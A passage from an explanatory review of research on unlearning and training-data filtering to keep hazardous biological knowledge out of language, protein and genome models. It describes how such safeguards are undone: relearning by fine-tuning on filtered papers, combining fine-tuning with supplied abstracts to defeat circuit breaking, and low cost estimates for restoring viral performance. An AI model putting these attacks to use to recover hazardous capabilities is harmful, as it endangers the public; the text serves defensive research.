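In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for a more efficient way to prevent relearning by studying why it is so easy. An activation with thousands of numbers is a point in a space with thousands of directions. Across many texts, these points vary a great deal along a few dominant directions and only slightly along the rest, which the researchers call minor components. They found that ordinary unlearning mostly moves activations along the dominant directions, and that retraining often reverses more than 90% of that movement.

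Their simplified theory predicts how much of the change retraining reverses along each direction:

share reversed ≈ 1 − e^(−k·σ²·T)

where σ² is the variance along that direction, T is the number of retraining steps and k is a constant. Suppose one direction has 100 times the variance of another. By the time retraining has reversed 90% of the change along the first, it has reversed only about 2% along the second.

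Their method, MCU, subtracts the dominant directions from the activations before calculating the unlearning loss, which pushes the changes into the minor components. They combined it with RMU and with MLP Breaking, which makes the outputs of the feedforward layers unlike the originals. They also combined it with CIR, a 2025 technique that removes dominant directions from the weight updates themselves. They used Deeb and Roger's test on held-out facts. The table shows accuracy for Llama 3.1 8B on filtered WMDP questions.

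| Method | Cybersecurity, after unlearning | Cybersecurity, after retraining | Biology, after unlearning | Biology, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 57.6% | – | 64.0% | – |
| RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% | 26.7% | 49.8% |
| RMU + MCU | 28.8% | 53.9% | 28.0% | 48.7% |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3% | 55.8% | 29.9% | 58.8% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% | 22.1% | 29.7% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9% | 31.6% | 22.8% | 26.4% |

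The last row shows a large improvement on the 2024 results. After retraining, the model scored close to chance on biology, and its general knowledge score had fallen by less than a point. RMU alone lowered that score by 12 points or more. But most of the improvement came from CIR. Adding MCU to RMU lowered the scores after retraining by about one point, and adding it to CIR lowered them by another three to six.

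Xiao and colleagues describe the minor components as holding information specific to individual examples, so a method that changes these components may be hiding each fact separately rather than removing it. Deeb and Roger warned that their test could miss this case. A comparison with a reference model would help settle the question, but the main results don't include one. The researchers tested mainly against relearning and left adversarial prompts and weight compression for later work.

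*Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (2026) tested a newer method against both adversarial prompts and retraining. An attacker with at most 50 examples needed 820 training steps to bring the model back to 90% of its original performance, compared with 290 for an older method. Adversarial prompts still gave a recovery score of 38.4%, down from 53.6%. This is an improvement, but anyone who can fine-tune a model can easily run 820 steps on 50 examples. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, which covers research up to mid-2026, found no method that reliably makes a model equivalent to one retrained without the data.

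## Language models trained without a subject

A developer can keep a model from learning a subject by leaving it out of the training data, instead of deleting it from the finished model. The result should be close to the reference model that unlearning methods are meant to imitate. But the developer has to choose what to leave out before training starts, and correcting a mistake may take another pretraining run. Testing the method is also expensive, because it takes at least two runs, one with the subject and one without. Most public evidence comes from a few experiments since 2025, on biological threats and medicine.

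### A filter for biological threats

In August 2025, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues released *Deep Ignorance*, a study by the non-profit research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion came from web pages, and the other 50 billion, used for mid-training, included many more scientific papers and worked questions. They trained one model on the whole corpus and the others on versions without text related to biological threats. The models had the same design and amount of training, so filtering the data is the most likely cause of any consistent difference in what they know.

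The web pages alone came to about 410 million documents, too many to process with a large language model at reasonable cost. The researchers therefore built a two-stage filter.

The first stage checks each document against a list of 6,178 technical terms. A language model extracted candidate terms from about 15,000 papers that the makers of WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, had marked as relevant. The researchers compared these papers with a set of general biology papers and kept a term only if at least 40% of its uses across both sets were in the marked papers. A document containing fewer than two of the terms passes immediately. This step needs only a text search, and it cleared more than 90% of documents.

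In a test sample that included ordinary web pages, the list caught 98% of the relevant documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were relevant. A second stage can therefore review the flagged documents using ModernBERT, a small language model that the researchers trained on about 198,000 labelled documents to distinguish the unwanted subject from ordinary biology. The model estimates the probability that each part of a document belongs to the unwanted subject, and the filter discards the document if any part scores above about 1%. The threshold is this low so that the filter misses few relevant documents, but it also removes many harmless ones.

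In the strong version, the researchers skipped the second stage and discarded every document the list flagged. This removed 8.42% of documents from pretraining and 9.36% from mid-training. In the weak version, they also used the list alone in pretraining but added the classifier in mid-training, where this version removed 4.96% of documents. Building both stages and running them on the whole corpus would add 0.83% to the computation needed to train a model.

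### What the filtered models knew

Multiple-choice questions can make a model look more knowledgeable than it is. On WMDP's biology questions, always picking the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. Three other language models each got more than half of the questions right when they saw only the answer options. O'Brien and colleagues set aside the 405 questions that all three could answer this way and kept the other 868. They also made a harder version, with 1,076 questions, in which the model never sees the four options together. It calculates how probable each answer is by itself, and the most probable one counts as its choice.

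| Training data | Multiple choice, 868 questions | Answers scored separately | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |
| Both stages throughout | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% |

When the researchers scored the answers separately, the filtered models did no better than guessing. They still got about 35% on multiple choice, perhaps by ruling out implausible options or reasoning from general biology. The weak-filter model got 57% on the 405 questions the researchers had set aside, so an audit using the full test would have overestimated what it knew.

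The filtered models might have scored lower because the filter had removed exam-style text along with the biology, leaving them less used to such questions. To check this, the researchers trained an unfiltered and a filtered model on nearly 99,000 general exam questions. Both gained about two points and the gap stayed almost the same, so the filtered model did know less biology.

The unfiltered model is weak by current standards. The researchers stopped training once it scored 50% on the original biology test, so on the cleaned-up multiple-choice version, filtering could lower the score by only about 18 points before it reached chance. The results don't show how well the same filter would work for a model that scored 80% without it.

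### Fine-tuning on the missing papers

O'Brien's team then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on 24,453 papers about the filtered subject. They went through the papers twice, which took about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The papers included the ones the test questions came from, so this attack supplied the answers about as directly as scientific papers can.

The filtered models improved but were still "noticeably worse" than the unfiltered one after 300 million tokens, according to *Deep Ignorance*, EleutherAI's plain-language account of the study. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) estimates that outside testers can undo the best post-training defences in several hundred steps, even when the developers of those defences report resistance to thousands.

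The filtered models probably learned slowly because they had to learn the facts from scratch, while a model that has been through unlearning often still has them in its weights.

Another experiment supports this explanation. When the researchers fine-tuned the models on Wikipedia articles, which contained almost nothing on the subject, the filtered models' scores on biological threats did not change. This comes closer to testing removal than the first attack did, because the articles could bring back only what was already in the weights.

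In a University of Oxford announcement, Casper said that the filtered model had "no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". This overstates the result, since the filtered models did learn from the papers. EleutherAI more carefully calls the property tamper resistance rather than robustness, because it expects enough good data to overcome the filter.

### When the user supplies the text

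A filtered model can still answer questions about the missing subject when it is given text that contains the answers. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of 1,000 papers on the filtered subject. An expert would know the answers, and a novice could easily find them in the abstract. The filtered models did little better than guessing without the abstracts, but nearly as well as the unfiltered model when they were given them.

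These models were in the same position as the model that had the lighthouse date only in its context. Filtering out one subject hardly affects reading comprehension, which models learn from the rest of the corpus.

How serious this limit is depends on what the model adds to the document. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can search for a paper can also read it without a model's help. But the person may not understand it, and the model could explain it or combine it with other papers. Casper and colleagues suspect that a model ignorant of a subject, like a human novice, would be worse at finding and using documents about it than a model that knows the subject. They know of no direct test in large models. The 1,000 questions don't settle this, because each came with exactly the right abstract.

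### Circuit breaking as a second layer

O'Brien's team combined filtering with circuit breaking, a kind of post-training that disrupts a model's processing when it meets a chosen subject. Suppose a layer of the original model responds to a hazardous sentence with the activation h₀, and the same layer responds with h during the new training. The similarity of their directions is

cos(h, h₀) = (h · h₀) / (‖h‖ × ‖h₀‖)

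which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Training pushes this number towards zero on hazardous text. If h₀ is (1, 2), for example, h might become (2, −1), because 1 × 2 + 2 × (−1) = 0. Later layers can then no longer find the information in its usual place. As in RMU, a second part of the loss protects ordinary text, but RMU pushes all hazardous activations towards a single random target.

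Unlike filtering, circuit breaking made it hard for models to answer questions about the filtered subject even when the abstract contained the answer. Models with both defences also resisted prompts containing 16 worked examples better than models with filtering alone.

But fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text was enough to make circuit breaking ineffective, even though the text taught the model nothing about biological threats. The researchers then combined the two attacks by fine-tuning the models and supplying the abstract. No defence they tested withstood the combination, which is unsurprising because the fine-tuning undoes the circuit breaking and the abstract supplies the knowledge that the filter kept out. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can carry out both attacks.

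The team also tried teaching the models false biology by having a language model rewrite the hazardous papers. One version contained errors that a non-expert wouldn't notice, and the other changed the content drastically. Adding these papers to mid-training gave no convincing benefit over filtering, and often raised the filtered models' scores on the biology test. The researchers suspect that the models still learned the subject's vocabulary from the false papers, which helped them guess.

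### Removing words instead of documents

A document filter has to keep or discard a whole text. Suppose a history of the Quillan Point lighthouse includes two sentences about how a doctor treated a keeper's fever. A filter for medicine must either keep those sentences or discard the whole history. In January 2026, Rathi and Radford tested a filter that classifies each token separately. Their models were too small to have dangerous abilities worth measuring, so they chose medicine as the subject to remove and biology as the closest subject to keep.

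They filtered tokens in two ways. With masking, the model reads the medical words as context, but the training program ignores its predictions of them. With removal, a placeholder also replaces the words, so the model never sees them.

Rathi and Radford labelled tokens with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which have a recognisable meaning. They found 600 medical features in Gemma 2, an open model from Google. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them, and the label could spread to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one. This let them mark a whole phrase such as "insert the catheter" instead of only its last word. They then trained a much smaller model on these labels to label the full corpus. This model needs to read the words on both sides of a token, since "virus" can mean an illness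 or a computer program.

They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and measured the filter's effect as a slowdown in compute:

slowdown = C / C₀(L)

Here C is the computation used to train the filtered model, L is its loss on medical text, and C₀(L) is the computation an unfiltered model needs to reach the same loss. For the largest model, the slowdown was about 30 with document filtering and more than 7,000 with token removal. An unfiltered model could therefore predict medical text as well as the token-filtered one with less than 1/7,000 of the training computation.

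A 7,000-fold slowdown reflects a much smaller proportional difference in loss. If every tenfold increase in computation lowers the loss by 11%, a 7,000-fold slowdown corresponds to a loss about 56% higher, and a 30-fold slowdown to one about 19% higher. The largest model took somewhat less than 1,000 times the computation of the smallest, so the figure of 7,000 probably relies on extending the curve beyond the models that the researchers trained. It also doesn't mean that an attacker needs 7,000 times as much computation to restore the knowledge.

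In other tests, the filtered models scored near chance on questions from Indian medical entrance exams and the US medical licensing exam. Token filtering slightly lowered their biology scores but not their scores in other sciences or the humanities. When Rathi and Radford asked common health questions, the token-filtered models answered correctly between a tenth and a twentieth as often as the unfiltered model, and one wrote that bone cysts are a type of bacteria.

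Token removal also made fine-tuning attacks require more data. To match the unfiltered model on medical text, the largest token-removal model needed 13 times as many fine-tuning tokens as a model treated with RMU. The factor was 3 for masking and 1.5 for document filtering.

Filtering also became more effective as models grew. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) found the same trend in models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters. They suggest that a small model gets better at predicting virology papers mainly by getting better at English, which filtering doesn't prevent. A larger model has already learned most of the English, so more of its further improvement has to come from learning virology. The trend may not continue indefinitely, because very capable models might learn a lot from the few passages a filter misses.

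Even a small rise in labelling errors makes filtering much less effective, as Rathi and Radford found when they deliberately flipped some of their labels. A developer can compensate by removing more borderline text, but this makes the model somewhat worse at everything. When Roland and colleagues left half of their training data unlabelled, a filtered model still learned most of what the filter was meant to keep out, predicting text on the unwanted subjects as well as an ordinary model that had completed 85% of its training.

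### Refusing questions about an unknown subject

Developers may still want a filtered model to decline medical questions, since a wrong answer can hurt someone. The model would have to recognise those questions, which might require understanding medicine. In earlier studies, models that had read less toxic language were worse at recognising it and harder to train to respond to it properly.

Rathi and Radford trained their largest models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary requests, then tested them on new examples of both. The model trained with token removal refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary requests. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions.

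The researchers' explanation is that a model can tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones without understanding the unfamiliar ones. After token removal, medical words are nearly new to the model, so it can learn to refuse whenever they appear. Document filtering leaves stray medical words in other texts, which may make them harder to distinguish from familiar words. Toxic language consists mostly of ordinary words, so a model can't recognise it this way.

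In a further test that supports this explanation, Rathi and Radford trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activity. In the filtered models, the classifiers could tell medical text from other text almost as well as in the unfiltered one, but they struggled to tell neurology from infectious disease. A developer therefore probably couldn't train a filtered model to discuss one branch of medicine and refuse another. The model might also refuse harmless questions about other subjects it had never read about, but the researchers did not test this.

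O'Brien and colleagues similarly distinguish knowledge from tendencies. Precise scientific facts come from a small share of documents, and filtering can keep a model from learning them. Filtering has not reliably prevented tendencies such as insulting people or complying with harmful requests, which don't depend on such facts.

### Training against medicine

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went a step further and used some of the filtered text as a negative example. They removed the most medical documents from a web corpus until they had taken out 20% of its tokens. Ordinary pretraining used the rest. After every 50 steps, the training program took one step in the opposite direction on text from the most medical 5% of the original corpus. In simplified form, the two kinds of step are

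ordinary step: w ← w − η × gradient of the loss on the remaining text

suppression step: w ← w + c × η × gradient of the loss on medical text

where w stands for the weights, η sets the size of a step, and c makes the suppression steps three to five times larger. The plus sign means that the model gets worse at predicting medical text. Running training backwards on a finished model tends to damage its other abilities. Glarou and Jaggi suggest that it does less harm here because ordinary training continues between the suppression steps and keeps supporting those abilities.

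They then fine-tuned each model on articles from PubMed, a database of medical research, until it predicted unseen PubMed text as well as an unfiltered model. The table gives the results for models with about 1 billion parameters. The two middle columns show how much higher each model's loss was than the unfiltered model's on the correct answers to exam questions, before fine-tuning.

| Method | Extra loss, medicine | Extra loss, biology | Fine-tuning tokens needed to match the unfiltered model |
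|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 1.27 | 0.44 | 0.10 million |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 4.69 | 1.13 | 0.15 million |
| Token filtering | 3.04 | 1.01 | 0.23 million |
| Document filtering with DETER | 4.09 | 0.59 | 2.09 million |

The RMU model seemed to know the least medicine before fine-tuning, but it needed only 1.5 times as many fine-tuning tokens as filtering alone. DETER needed about 20 times as many as filtering alone, and it damaged knowledge of biology less than RMU or token filtering did. How little a model seems to know at first is therefore a poor predictor of how long it will resist fine-tuning.

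A smaller experiment, on a model with 113 million parameters, shows this even more clearly. Training programs use running averages of recent updates to help set the next one. Glarou and Jaggi normally kept separate averages for ordinary and suppression steps. When both kinds of step shared the same averages, the model's extra loss on medical text rose from 0.47 to 10.99. But the model was no harder to fine-tune, and nearly all the additional loss disappeared within a few steps.

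DETER's advantage grew with model size. With DETER, the number of fine-tuning tokens needed rose from 0.39 million at 113 million parameters to 2.09 million at 1 billion, while with filtering alone it stayed between 0.10 and 0.13 million. The advantage was less lasting on exam questions. By the end of a longer attack, the token-filtered models had caught up with the DETER models on medical questions.

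These token counts are small in absolute terms. A novel might contain 0.10 million tokens, and 2.09 million is about 0.01% of what the largest model read in pretraining. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, fine-tuning on 2.09 million tokens takes about 1.3 × 10¹⁶ operations, or less than a minute on one modern AI chip. DETER therefore raises the computing cost from a fraction of a cent to a few cents. Glarou and Jaggi accept that the budgets are small and describe their aim as raising the cost of learning the subject.

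### Why 0.10 million and 300 million tokens can both be right

Filtering alone remained effective for only 0.10 million tokens in one study and for more than 300 million in the other, but the two figures measure different things.

| | Deep Ignorance | DETER |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 6.9 billion | 1.03 billion |
| Pretraining | 550 billion tokens | about 21 billion tokens |
| Measure of knowledge | Correct answers to exam questions | Loss on unseen medical papers |
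| Meaning of the figure | A fixed budget, after which the filtered model was still behind | The point at which the filtered model caught up |

Most of the difference probably comes from how the studies measure knowledge. Loss on medical papers is an average over every token, and most of those tokens are ordinary words, common technical terms and stock phrases. A model can learn to predict many of these from a few dozen papers. The unfiltered model in DETER had trained on educational web pages, so it wasn't especially good at predicting PubMed's style either. The filtered model could therefore match its average loss without learning much medicine. An exam question about a particular virus, however, may depend on a fact that appears in one sentence of one paper.

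The two studies also stopped at different points. Glarou and Jaggi counted tokens until the filtered model reached the unfiltered model's loss, using the learning rate and schedule that got each model there with the fewest tokens. O'Brien and colleagues trained for a fixed 300 million tokens, and the filtered models had still not caught up, so that figure is not the number they needed.

A model with almost seven times as many parameters needs almost seven times as much computation per token, but the number of tokens may not change much. In DETER, that number hardly varied with filtering alone as the models grew ninefold, though none of them came close to 6.9 billion parameters.

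Studies of tamper resistance variously measure attacks in tokens, steps, computation or money, which makes the results hard to compare, as Casper and colleagues point out. Steps are especially misleading. Each fine-tuning step in Deep Ignorance covered about 33,000 tokens, while each pretraining step covered about 4.2 million. With steps as large as those in pretraining, the 305 million tokens of fine-tuning would take about 73 steps instead of 10,000. Results also depend on the learning rate, the choice of text and how long the attacker persists, so a study can show only that a defence withstood the attacks its researchers tried.

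### Under 100 dollars, given the data

Maiwald and colleagues estimate that anyone could undo the Deep Ignorance filter for less than $100. O'Brien's four fine-tuning runs took about 17 hours on two H200 chips. Maiwald's team estimates that a single run would need close to 10 chip-hours, or $50 at $5 per chip-hour. Training the original model took about 15,600 chip-hours.

The estimate assumes that this one run was enough to restore the lost performance, but the filtered models were still behind when it ended. Catching up fully might take a longer run or more papers. This hardly changes the conclusion, since someone who can pay for 10 hours can usually pay for 30. Casper and colleagues likewise say that such an attack may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

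Maiwald's team assume that the attacker already has suitable text and knows how to fine-tune a model. O'Brien and colleagues think obtaining the text may be the obstacle. Since WMDP cost over $200,000 to develop, they suggest that a comparable collection for fine-tuning might cost tens of thousands of dollars and need substantial expert help. Material with real instructions for causing harm would be harder to find than their relatively harmless substitute.

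This argument is stronger for some kinds of knowledge than for others. The papers used in the attack came from PubMed, which anyone can search, and a rough collection might work nearly as well as one checked by experts. Nobody has measured how much the quality of the collection matters. Filtering protects much better when the knowledge is scattered, secret or never written down, because the attacker has little or nothing to train on.

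Filtering therefore stops people who can only ask questions, and people who fine-tune a model on whatever text is readily available. It delays a determined user with technical skill and a library of relevant papers by perhaps a day of computing.

### What legitimate users lose

Medicine is a convenient subject for experiments, but few people would want a general model that knew nothing about it. Such a model couldn't explain a prescription, and it might confidently give nonsensical answers to health questions unless its developer also trained it to refuse. Removing knowledge of biological threats has a less obvious downside. General knowledge scores fell by less than two points in all the filtered models, and by 0.1 points with the weak filter.

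That test covers school and university subjects, so it measures little of what a vaccine researcher would lose. The keyword list included "inactivated vaccine", "memory B cells" and "immunosuppressive therapies", and the strong filter removed any document containing at least two listed terms. To limit the damage, O'Brien's team replaced some of the removed text with documents that the keyword list had flagged but the classifier had approved, which kept the share of scientific text in the corpus similar. They did not test the models on advanced but harmless work in virology.

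A narrower filter would spare more of this work but might not achieve much. Casper and colleagues conclude from several studies that filtering works best when it removes a whole scientific field, and less well for a niche topic. They also cite a filter that OpenAI found ineffective in its open model gpt-oss, though companies publish too little about their filters to explain why. A capable model can sometimes reconstruct a missing part of a subject from the rest, so the developer may have to remove much useful science to keep out a little dangerous knowledge.

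A company that keeps its weights private can restore some of that science for people it trusts. The filtered model can still use text it is given, so the company could connect it to a database of restricted papers for approved researchers. It could also continue training a copy on the missing documents, which Rathi and Radford expect to cost much less than training a new model from scratch.

Roland and colleagues propose serving both groups with one model. They add a small removable module for each sensitive subject to the network's feedforward layers. Training on virology papers always updates the virology module but updates the shared weights only about half the time. Most of what the model learns about virology then ends up in the module, and deleting the module leaves a model much like one trained on filtered data. A single training run with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear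 physics and an uncommon programming language could provide all 16 combinations of included and deleted modules, whereas filtering would need a separate run for each.

The modules also worked better than filtering when labels were missing. With half of the data unlabelled, a model without its modules predicted text on the removed subjects only as well as an ordinary model that had completed 60% of its training. A model trained on filtered data did as well as one that had completed 85%. The researchers think that once a module has begun to specialise, it also absorbs most of what the model learns from unlabelled text on the same subject. They have not tested whether the separation survives post-training or works in models with more than 5 billion parameters. The method also can't separate abilities that depend on the same knowledge, such as finding a security flaw to repair it and finding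 one to exploit it.

Filtering is easiest to justify for open-weight models and for subjects that few users need. A company running a private model can check requests and block accounts, so it gains less from filtering. The developer of an open model loses that control at release. For subjects such as making biological weapons, delaying someone trying to restore that knowledge by even a few days, and forcing them to find a specialist collection of papers, may justify making the model slightly worse at virology. The same delay would be a poor reason to remove all medical knowledge from a general model.

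## Protein and genome models trained without viruses

Developers also filter the training data of models that learn from biological sequences instead of text, such as the amino acids in a protein or the bases in a genome. Biologists use these models to study disease and design new molecules. Many are open-weight and much smaller than general language models, so they are easy to download and retrain. Developers left data on viruses out of two of the best known, Evo 2 and ESM3-open, to make them less useful for designing dangerous viruses.

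### Models that know only sequences

Proteins are built from 20 standard amino acids, and biologists write each as a letter. ESM-2, a family of protein models that Meta first released, learns to predict letters that have been hidden from a protein's sequence. For each gap, the model assigns a probability to each of the 20 amino acids. The loss is the same as a language model's, but ESM-2 sees the letters on both sides of the gap. A model that assigned equal probability to all 20 amino acids would have a loss of ln 20, or about 3.0 nats. To get a lower loss, it has to learn which amino acids tend to occur together, which depends on how proteins fold and what they do. *ESM3*, EvolutionaryScale's account of its newer protein model, describes the same kind of training, extended to a protein's three-dimensional structure and its function.

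Evo 2 is a model from the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California. It predicts the next letter in a DNA sequence, which is written in four letters, as a language model predicts the next token. According to Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code for all domains* (2025), it learned from 9.3 trillion letters, drawn from more than 128,000 genomes and other genetic data.

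A prompt for one of these models is usually a piece of sequence, which the model continues or completes. ESM3 also accepts part of a structure or keywords for a function. No prompt can make ESM-2 write an essay, because its inputs and outputs are amino acids. Unlike the general model behind the gift shop's chatbot, it has learned nothing about English or other subjects that a prompt could draw out.

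Such a narrow model can still be risky within its field. EvolutionaryScale reports that BioNTech and InstaDeep fine-tuned an earlier ESM model on the coronavirus's spike protein and flagged all 16 variants of concern before the World Health Organization designated them. The same knowledge could also help someone trying to make a dangerous variant, though they would still need a laboratory and people who know how to use it. *From prompts to genomes* notes that genome models have already produced working viruses that infect bacteria, and The New York Times (2026) reported in August that Arc Institute scientists had used AI to create new kinds of viruses for the first time.

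### What Evo 2 and ESM3-open never saw

In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues say they trained Evo 2 without the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. They kept the genomes of viruses that infect bacteria. They did not want an open model to spread "the capability to manipulate and design pathogenic human viruses".

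Their own tests suggested that the exclusion had worked. Evo 2 was poor at predicting the excluded genomes, and its ratings of mutations in human viruses did not correlate with the effects that laboratories had measured. When the team tried to make it generate proteins from human viruses, the output was effectively random. Brixi and colleagues warn that further training for a specific task may get around the exclusion. The Arc Institute was less careful when it announced that the scientists had "ensured that the model would not return productive answers" about these pathogens, which could only be true of the model as released.

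ESM3-open is a 1.4-billion-parameter version of ESM3. According to *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1*, its makers removed data related to viruses, along with some proteins from organisms on a US government list of dangerous agents and toxins. They also removed potentially harmful keywords from the part of the model that handles descriptions of function, which is closer to a restriction than to data filtering. AlphaFold 3, a model that predicts protein structures, has an ordinary restriction. Its public web server does not allow predictions for certain viral proteins, according to *Protein Set Transformer*.

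Evo 2's poor scores don't show how much the filter achieved, because nobody has trained an otherwise identical model with the excluded viruses included in its training data. Viral sequences may be harder to predict even without a filter. *Intrinsic dataset features drive mutational effect prediction by protein language models* found that ESM-2 predicts the effects of mutations less well for viral proteins than for cellular proteins, even though its makers did not filter out viruses. *Viral Proteins Reveal Geometry of Protein Language Models* (Bigot, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) found that in several ESM models, the internal representations of viral proteins lie between those of familiar cellular proteins and those of random strings of letters.

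### Four filters and five sizes of model

The October 2026 study by Maiwald and colleagues provides the missing comparison. They trained 23 models with the ESM-2 design, ranging from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Some were trained on a full corpus of about 50 million proteins and others on filtered versions of it. The filters were nested, so each one in the table also removed everything that the one above it did.

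| What the filter removed | Proteins removed | Share of the corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Proteins from virus families that infect humans | 55,929 | 0.11% |
| Proteins from virus families that infect eukaryotes | 130,503 | 0.26% |
| Proteins from all viruses | 434,907 | 0.88% |
| Proteins from all viruses, and similar proteins from other organisms | 2,363,337 | 4.77% |

The broadest filter removed more than four non-viral proteins for every viral one. Viruses and the organisms they infect have many similar proteins, so a model can learn something about viruses from data that contains no viral proteins.

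Maiwald's team tested the models on three tasks. In the simplest, filling in hidden amino acids, every filtered model did worse on viral proteins. Among the models with 650 million parameters, the narrowest filter raised the loss on these proteins by 0.102 nats. The broadest raised it by 0.161 nats, which means that the model gave the right amino acid about 15% less probability, on average. The broadest filter removed 42 times as many proteins as the narrowest but raised the loss only 1.6 times as much. On non-viral proteins, filtering changed the loss by no more than 0.008 nats at any model size.

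The next task used laboratory measurements of the effects of replacing one amino acid in a protein with another. The model ranked the mutations, and the researchers scored how closely its ranking matched the measured one. A score of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. Removing all viruses from the training data lowered the average score on viral proteins by 0.068 at 650 million parameters and 0.124 at 3 billion. It had no clear effect in smaller models.

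The last task was to predict which distant parts of a protein's chain touch once it folds. Filtering out all viruses lowered precision on viral proteins by 1.6 percentage points at 150 million parameters and 2.8 points at 3 billion. The largest filtered models scored 0.6 to 0.7 points higher on non-viral proteins.

Filtering had a larger effect on larger models because the unfiltered models gained more from their size on viral proteins. Between 8 million and 3 billion parameters, the unfiltered model's score for ranking viral mutations rose by 0.196, while the score of the model trained without viruses rose by 0.071. The filtered model therefore made about a third of the normal progress on viruses without training on any. On non-viral proteins, the two models improved almost equally, by 0.232 and 0.231. Filtering also has a larger effect on larger language models.

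The researchers trained each model only once, so the differences between model sizes are somewhat uncertain. They stopped training after 150,000 steps, compared with 500,000 for the original ESM-2. The effect of filtering on viral proteins was still growing at that point, so longer training would probably make it larger.

### One family accounts for most of the loss

The loss of performance differed greatly between viruses, which the averages don't show. In the largest model trained without any viruses, retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, accounted for about 77.5% of the total loss of performance at filling in amino acids. This figure counts only families with at least 20 test sequences.

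The mutation results also varied by virus family. Six of the 31 viral tests were on retroviruses. Scores on those six fell by an average of 0.342, accounting for about half of the total decline. Retroviruses were the only family in which the researchers could be confident that scores had fallen at all. In nine tests on the family that includes influenza, the average score fell by 0.018.

Maiwald and colleagues explain that the unfiltered models were already best at retroviruses. At 3 billion parameters, the model's loss on them was 1.05 nats, compared with 1.64 for the next-best family, so filtering could remove more of its ability there. ESM-2 is also weaker on viruses than some other protein models, and the same filter might do more damage to a better model. A developer can't assume that a filter has made a model worse at predicting a particular virus just because average performance across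 viruses has fallen.

Removing only some viral families from the training data of the 650-million-parameter model mostly affected its performance on those families. Its performance on the remaining families changed little, apparently because it had learned about each family mainly from that family's own sequences.

### What it costs to restore viral performance

Maiwald and colleagues measured how much computing it took to bring the filtered models up to the level of the unfiltered ones. The largest model took 12 to 20 hours on one H100, a common AI chip, which would cost 47 to 79 dollars. This is less than 0.5% of the computing used to train the model originally. Someone who wants a protein model that works well on viruses therefore needs far less computing to start from a filtered model than to train one from scratch.

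These figures are for fully recovering the ability to fill in hidden amino acids. Recovering the lost performance on mutations cost less, about 16 to 23 dollars by the same conversion.

The cost is close to the estimate for the filtered language model, but suitable data is easier to find because public databases already hold protein and genome sequences in a standard format, labelled by organism. Maiwald and colleagues therefore leave data collection out of their cost estimate, though they note that other kinds of data may be harder to get.

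These tests measure how well a model predicts viral proteins. Nobody has established how scores on them relate to the ability to cause harm, so restoring a model's performance does not necessarily make it dangerous. For the same reason, the tests can show whether filtering removed a capability, but not how much it reduced the risk.

### Carry-over between related species

Some of the missing knowledge can also come from related viruses. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, October 2025) describes fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2 on groups of related viral species, leaving one species out each time. In both trials, the model learned to predict sequences from the missing species about as well as it predicted harmless sequences from its original training data. This took less than one hour on a single H100 GPU.

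Carry-over was much weaker between more distant relatives. Biologists group species into genera and genera into families. When Wei's team left out a whole genus and trained on the rest of its family, the model improved by about 20% in one trial and did not improve significantly in the other, even after much longer training. The protein study found little carry-over between families. Removing one species from the training data therefore offers little protection if its close relatives remain. It is harder to get around a filter that removes the whole family without data on that family.

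In *ViroBench*, Ye, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 66 DNA and RNA models on viruses and found a similar limit. The models did worse on unfamiliar genera and on more recently discovered viruses. The variety of organisms in the training data mattered more than model size, and a small model retrained on more varied data did 67.5% better than its original version.

Fine-tuning has restored only part of Evo 2's performance on viruses it has never seen. Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, measured this by perplexity:

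perplexity = e^loss

A model that guesses evenly among the four DNA letters has a perplexity of 4. Evo 2's median perplexity on 12 held-out viral genomes was 3.83, only slightly better than guessing. After fine-tuning on other human viruses, it was 3.55, which is equivalent to giving the right letter a probability of about 28% instead of 26%. A control model fine-tuned on viruses that infect bacteria reached 3.73, and the difference between the two fine-tuned models was not statistically significant.

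Black's team also tested whether the models could pick out mutations with a particular effect in a virus absent from their training data. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the fine-tuned model scored 0.59, compared with 0.8 for a tool built for that purpose. Filtering a general biological model's training data may matter less than it seems, because someone with a specific aim can use a better public tool.

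### Signals in a model that never saw the viruses

Wei and colleagues also report that Evo 2 contains useful information about viral mutations before any fine-tuning. They fitted a simple statistical predictor to the model's internal activity, using a small set of laboratory measurements. The predictor's rankings had a correlation of about 0.16 with the true ones, similar to the result from the ordinary output of an ESM-2 model whose training data included viruses.

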